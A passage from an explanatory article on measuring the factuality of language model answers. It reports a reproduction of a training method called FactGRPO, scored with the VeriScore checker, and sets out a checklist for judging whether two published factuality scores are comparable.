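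| Questions | 490 of 495 prompts; the other five were left out because FactGRPO stopped before giving an answer |
| Answer settings | The bare prompt; the likeliest next token each time; at most 1,024 tokens |
| Checker | VeriScore; model and software versions in the code repository |
| Evidence | Ten web search results per claim; evaluation dates in the repository |
| Unsettled claims | Count as unsupported |
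| Refusals and empty answers | No separate count of refusals; an answer without claims scores zero |
| Claims per answer | Untrained 27.6, of which 12.0 supported; FactGRPO 25.4, of which 10.1 supported |
| Precision, averaged over answers | Untrained 35.1%; FactGRPO 34.2% |
| F1@20 | Untrained 0.370; FactGRPO 0.383 |
| F1@20, relevant claims only | Untrained 0.325; FactGRPO 0.342 |
| Role of chance | Paired resampling of prompts, corrected for multiple comparisons; of these differences in precision and F1@20, only the last is significant |
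| Accuracy of the checker | Where two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of accepted claims and 65% of rejected ones |
| Other settings tried | With K = 23, the gain isn't significant; with Wikipedia as evidence, FactGRPO's precision is significantly higher |

In one training run, FactGRPO gained 0.017 in F1@20 on biographies after relevance filtering, but the gain wasn't significant at K = 23. An accurate summary would include these details, which "FactGRPO improves factuality" omits.

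A paper that tests a checker instead of a model should also report how many true and how many false claims the checker passed and flagged, how many verdicts failed or were missing, and the date for which the labels hold. It should explain how it combined the annotators' labels for each claim into one. Niwa and colleagues, for example, let a "supported" label override "not enough information", so one annotator who found good evidence could outweigh two who hadn't. A majority vote would have labelled such claims differently.

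### Can these two numbers be compared?

Readers can ask four questions about two published scores, in this order:

1. Do both use the same formula, including K and the treatment of refusals and empty answers? If not, recalculate one from its published counts. If the counts are missing, don't compare them.
2. Do both use the same version of the same questions, with the same ones left out? If not, the numbers describe different tasks.
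3. Do both use the same checker, evidence source and judge version? If not, look for an unchanged model that both papers scored. If its two scores differ by about as much as the gap in question, the gap could come entirely from the measurement.
4. Is the gap larger than chance and labelling errors would produce? Paired results for each question give the best answer. Usmanova and colleagues treated gaps below about 5 points as possible label noise, but that figure applies to their datasets and isn't a general threshold.

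FactGRPO's precision on biographies was 47.1% as published and 36.9% when reproduced. Both figures are VeriScore precision on prompts from the same source, so they appear comparable on the first two questions, but they are not comparable on the third. The untrained Llama model scored 25.9% in the original paper and 35.8% in the reproduction, a difference of 9.9 points, which is almost as large as the 10.2-point gap between the trained models.

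Comparing the gains within each paper, 21.2 points and 1.1 points, removes any constant difference in measurement, but not the difference in training, since the reproduction used a tenth of the steps. The difference in measurement may also not be constant, because the Wikipedia results show that a change of evidence can affect one model more than another.

A matching baseline can also be misleading. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model's precision was nearly the same in both papers, at 60.2% and 61.9%. But the original paper counted 30.7 supported claims per answer and the reproduction only 20.0, so their F1@K scores could differ widely.
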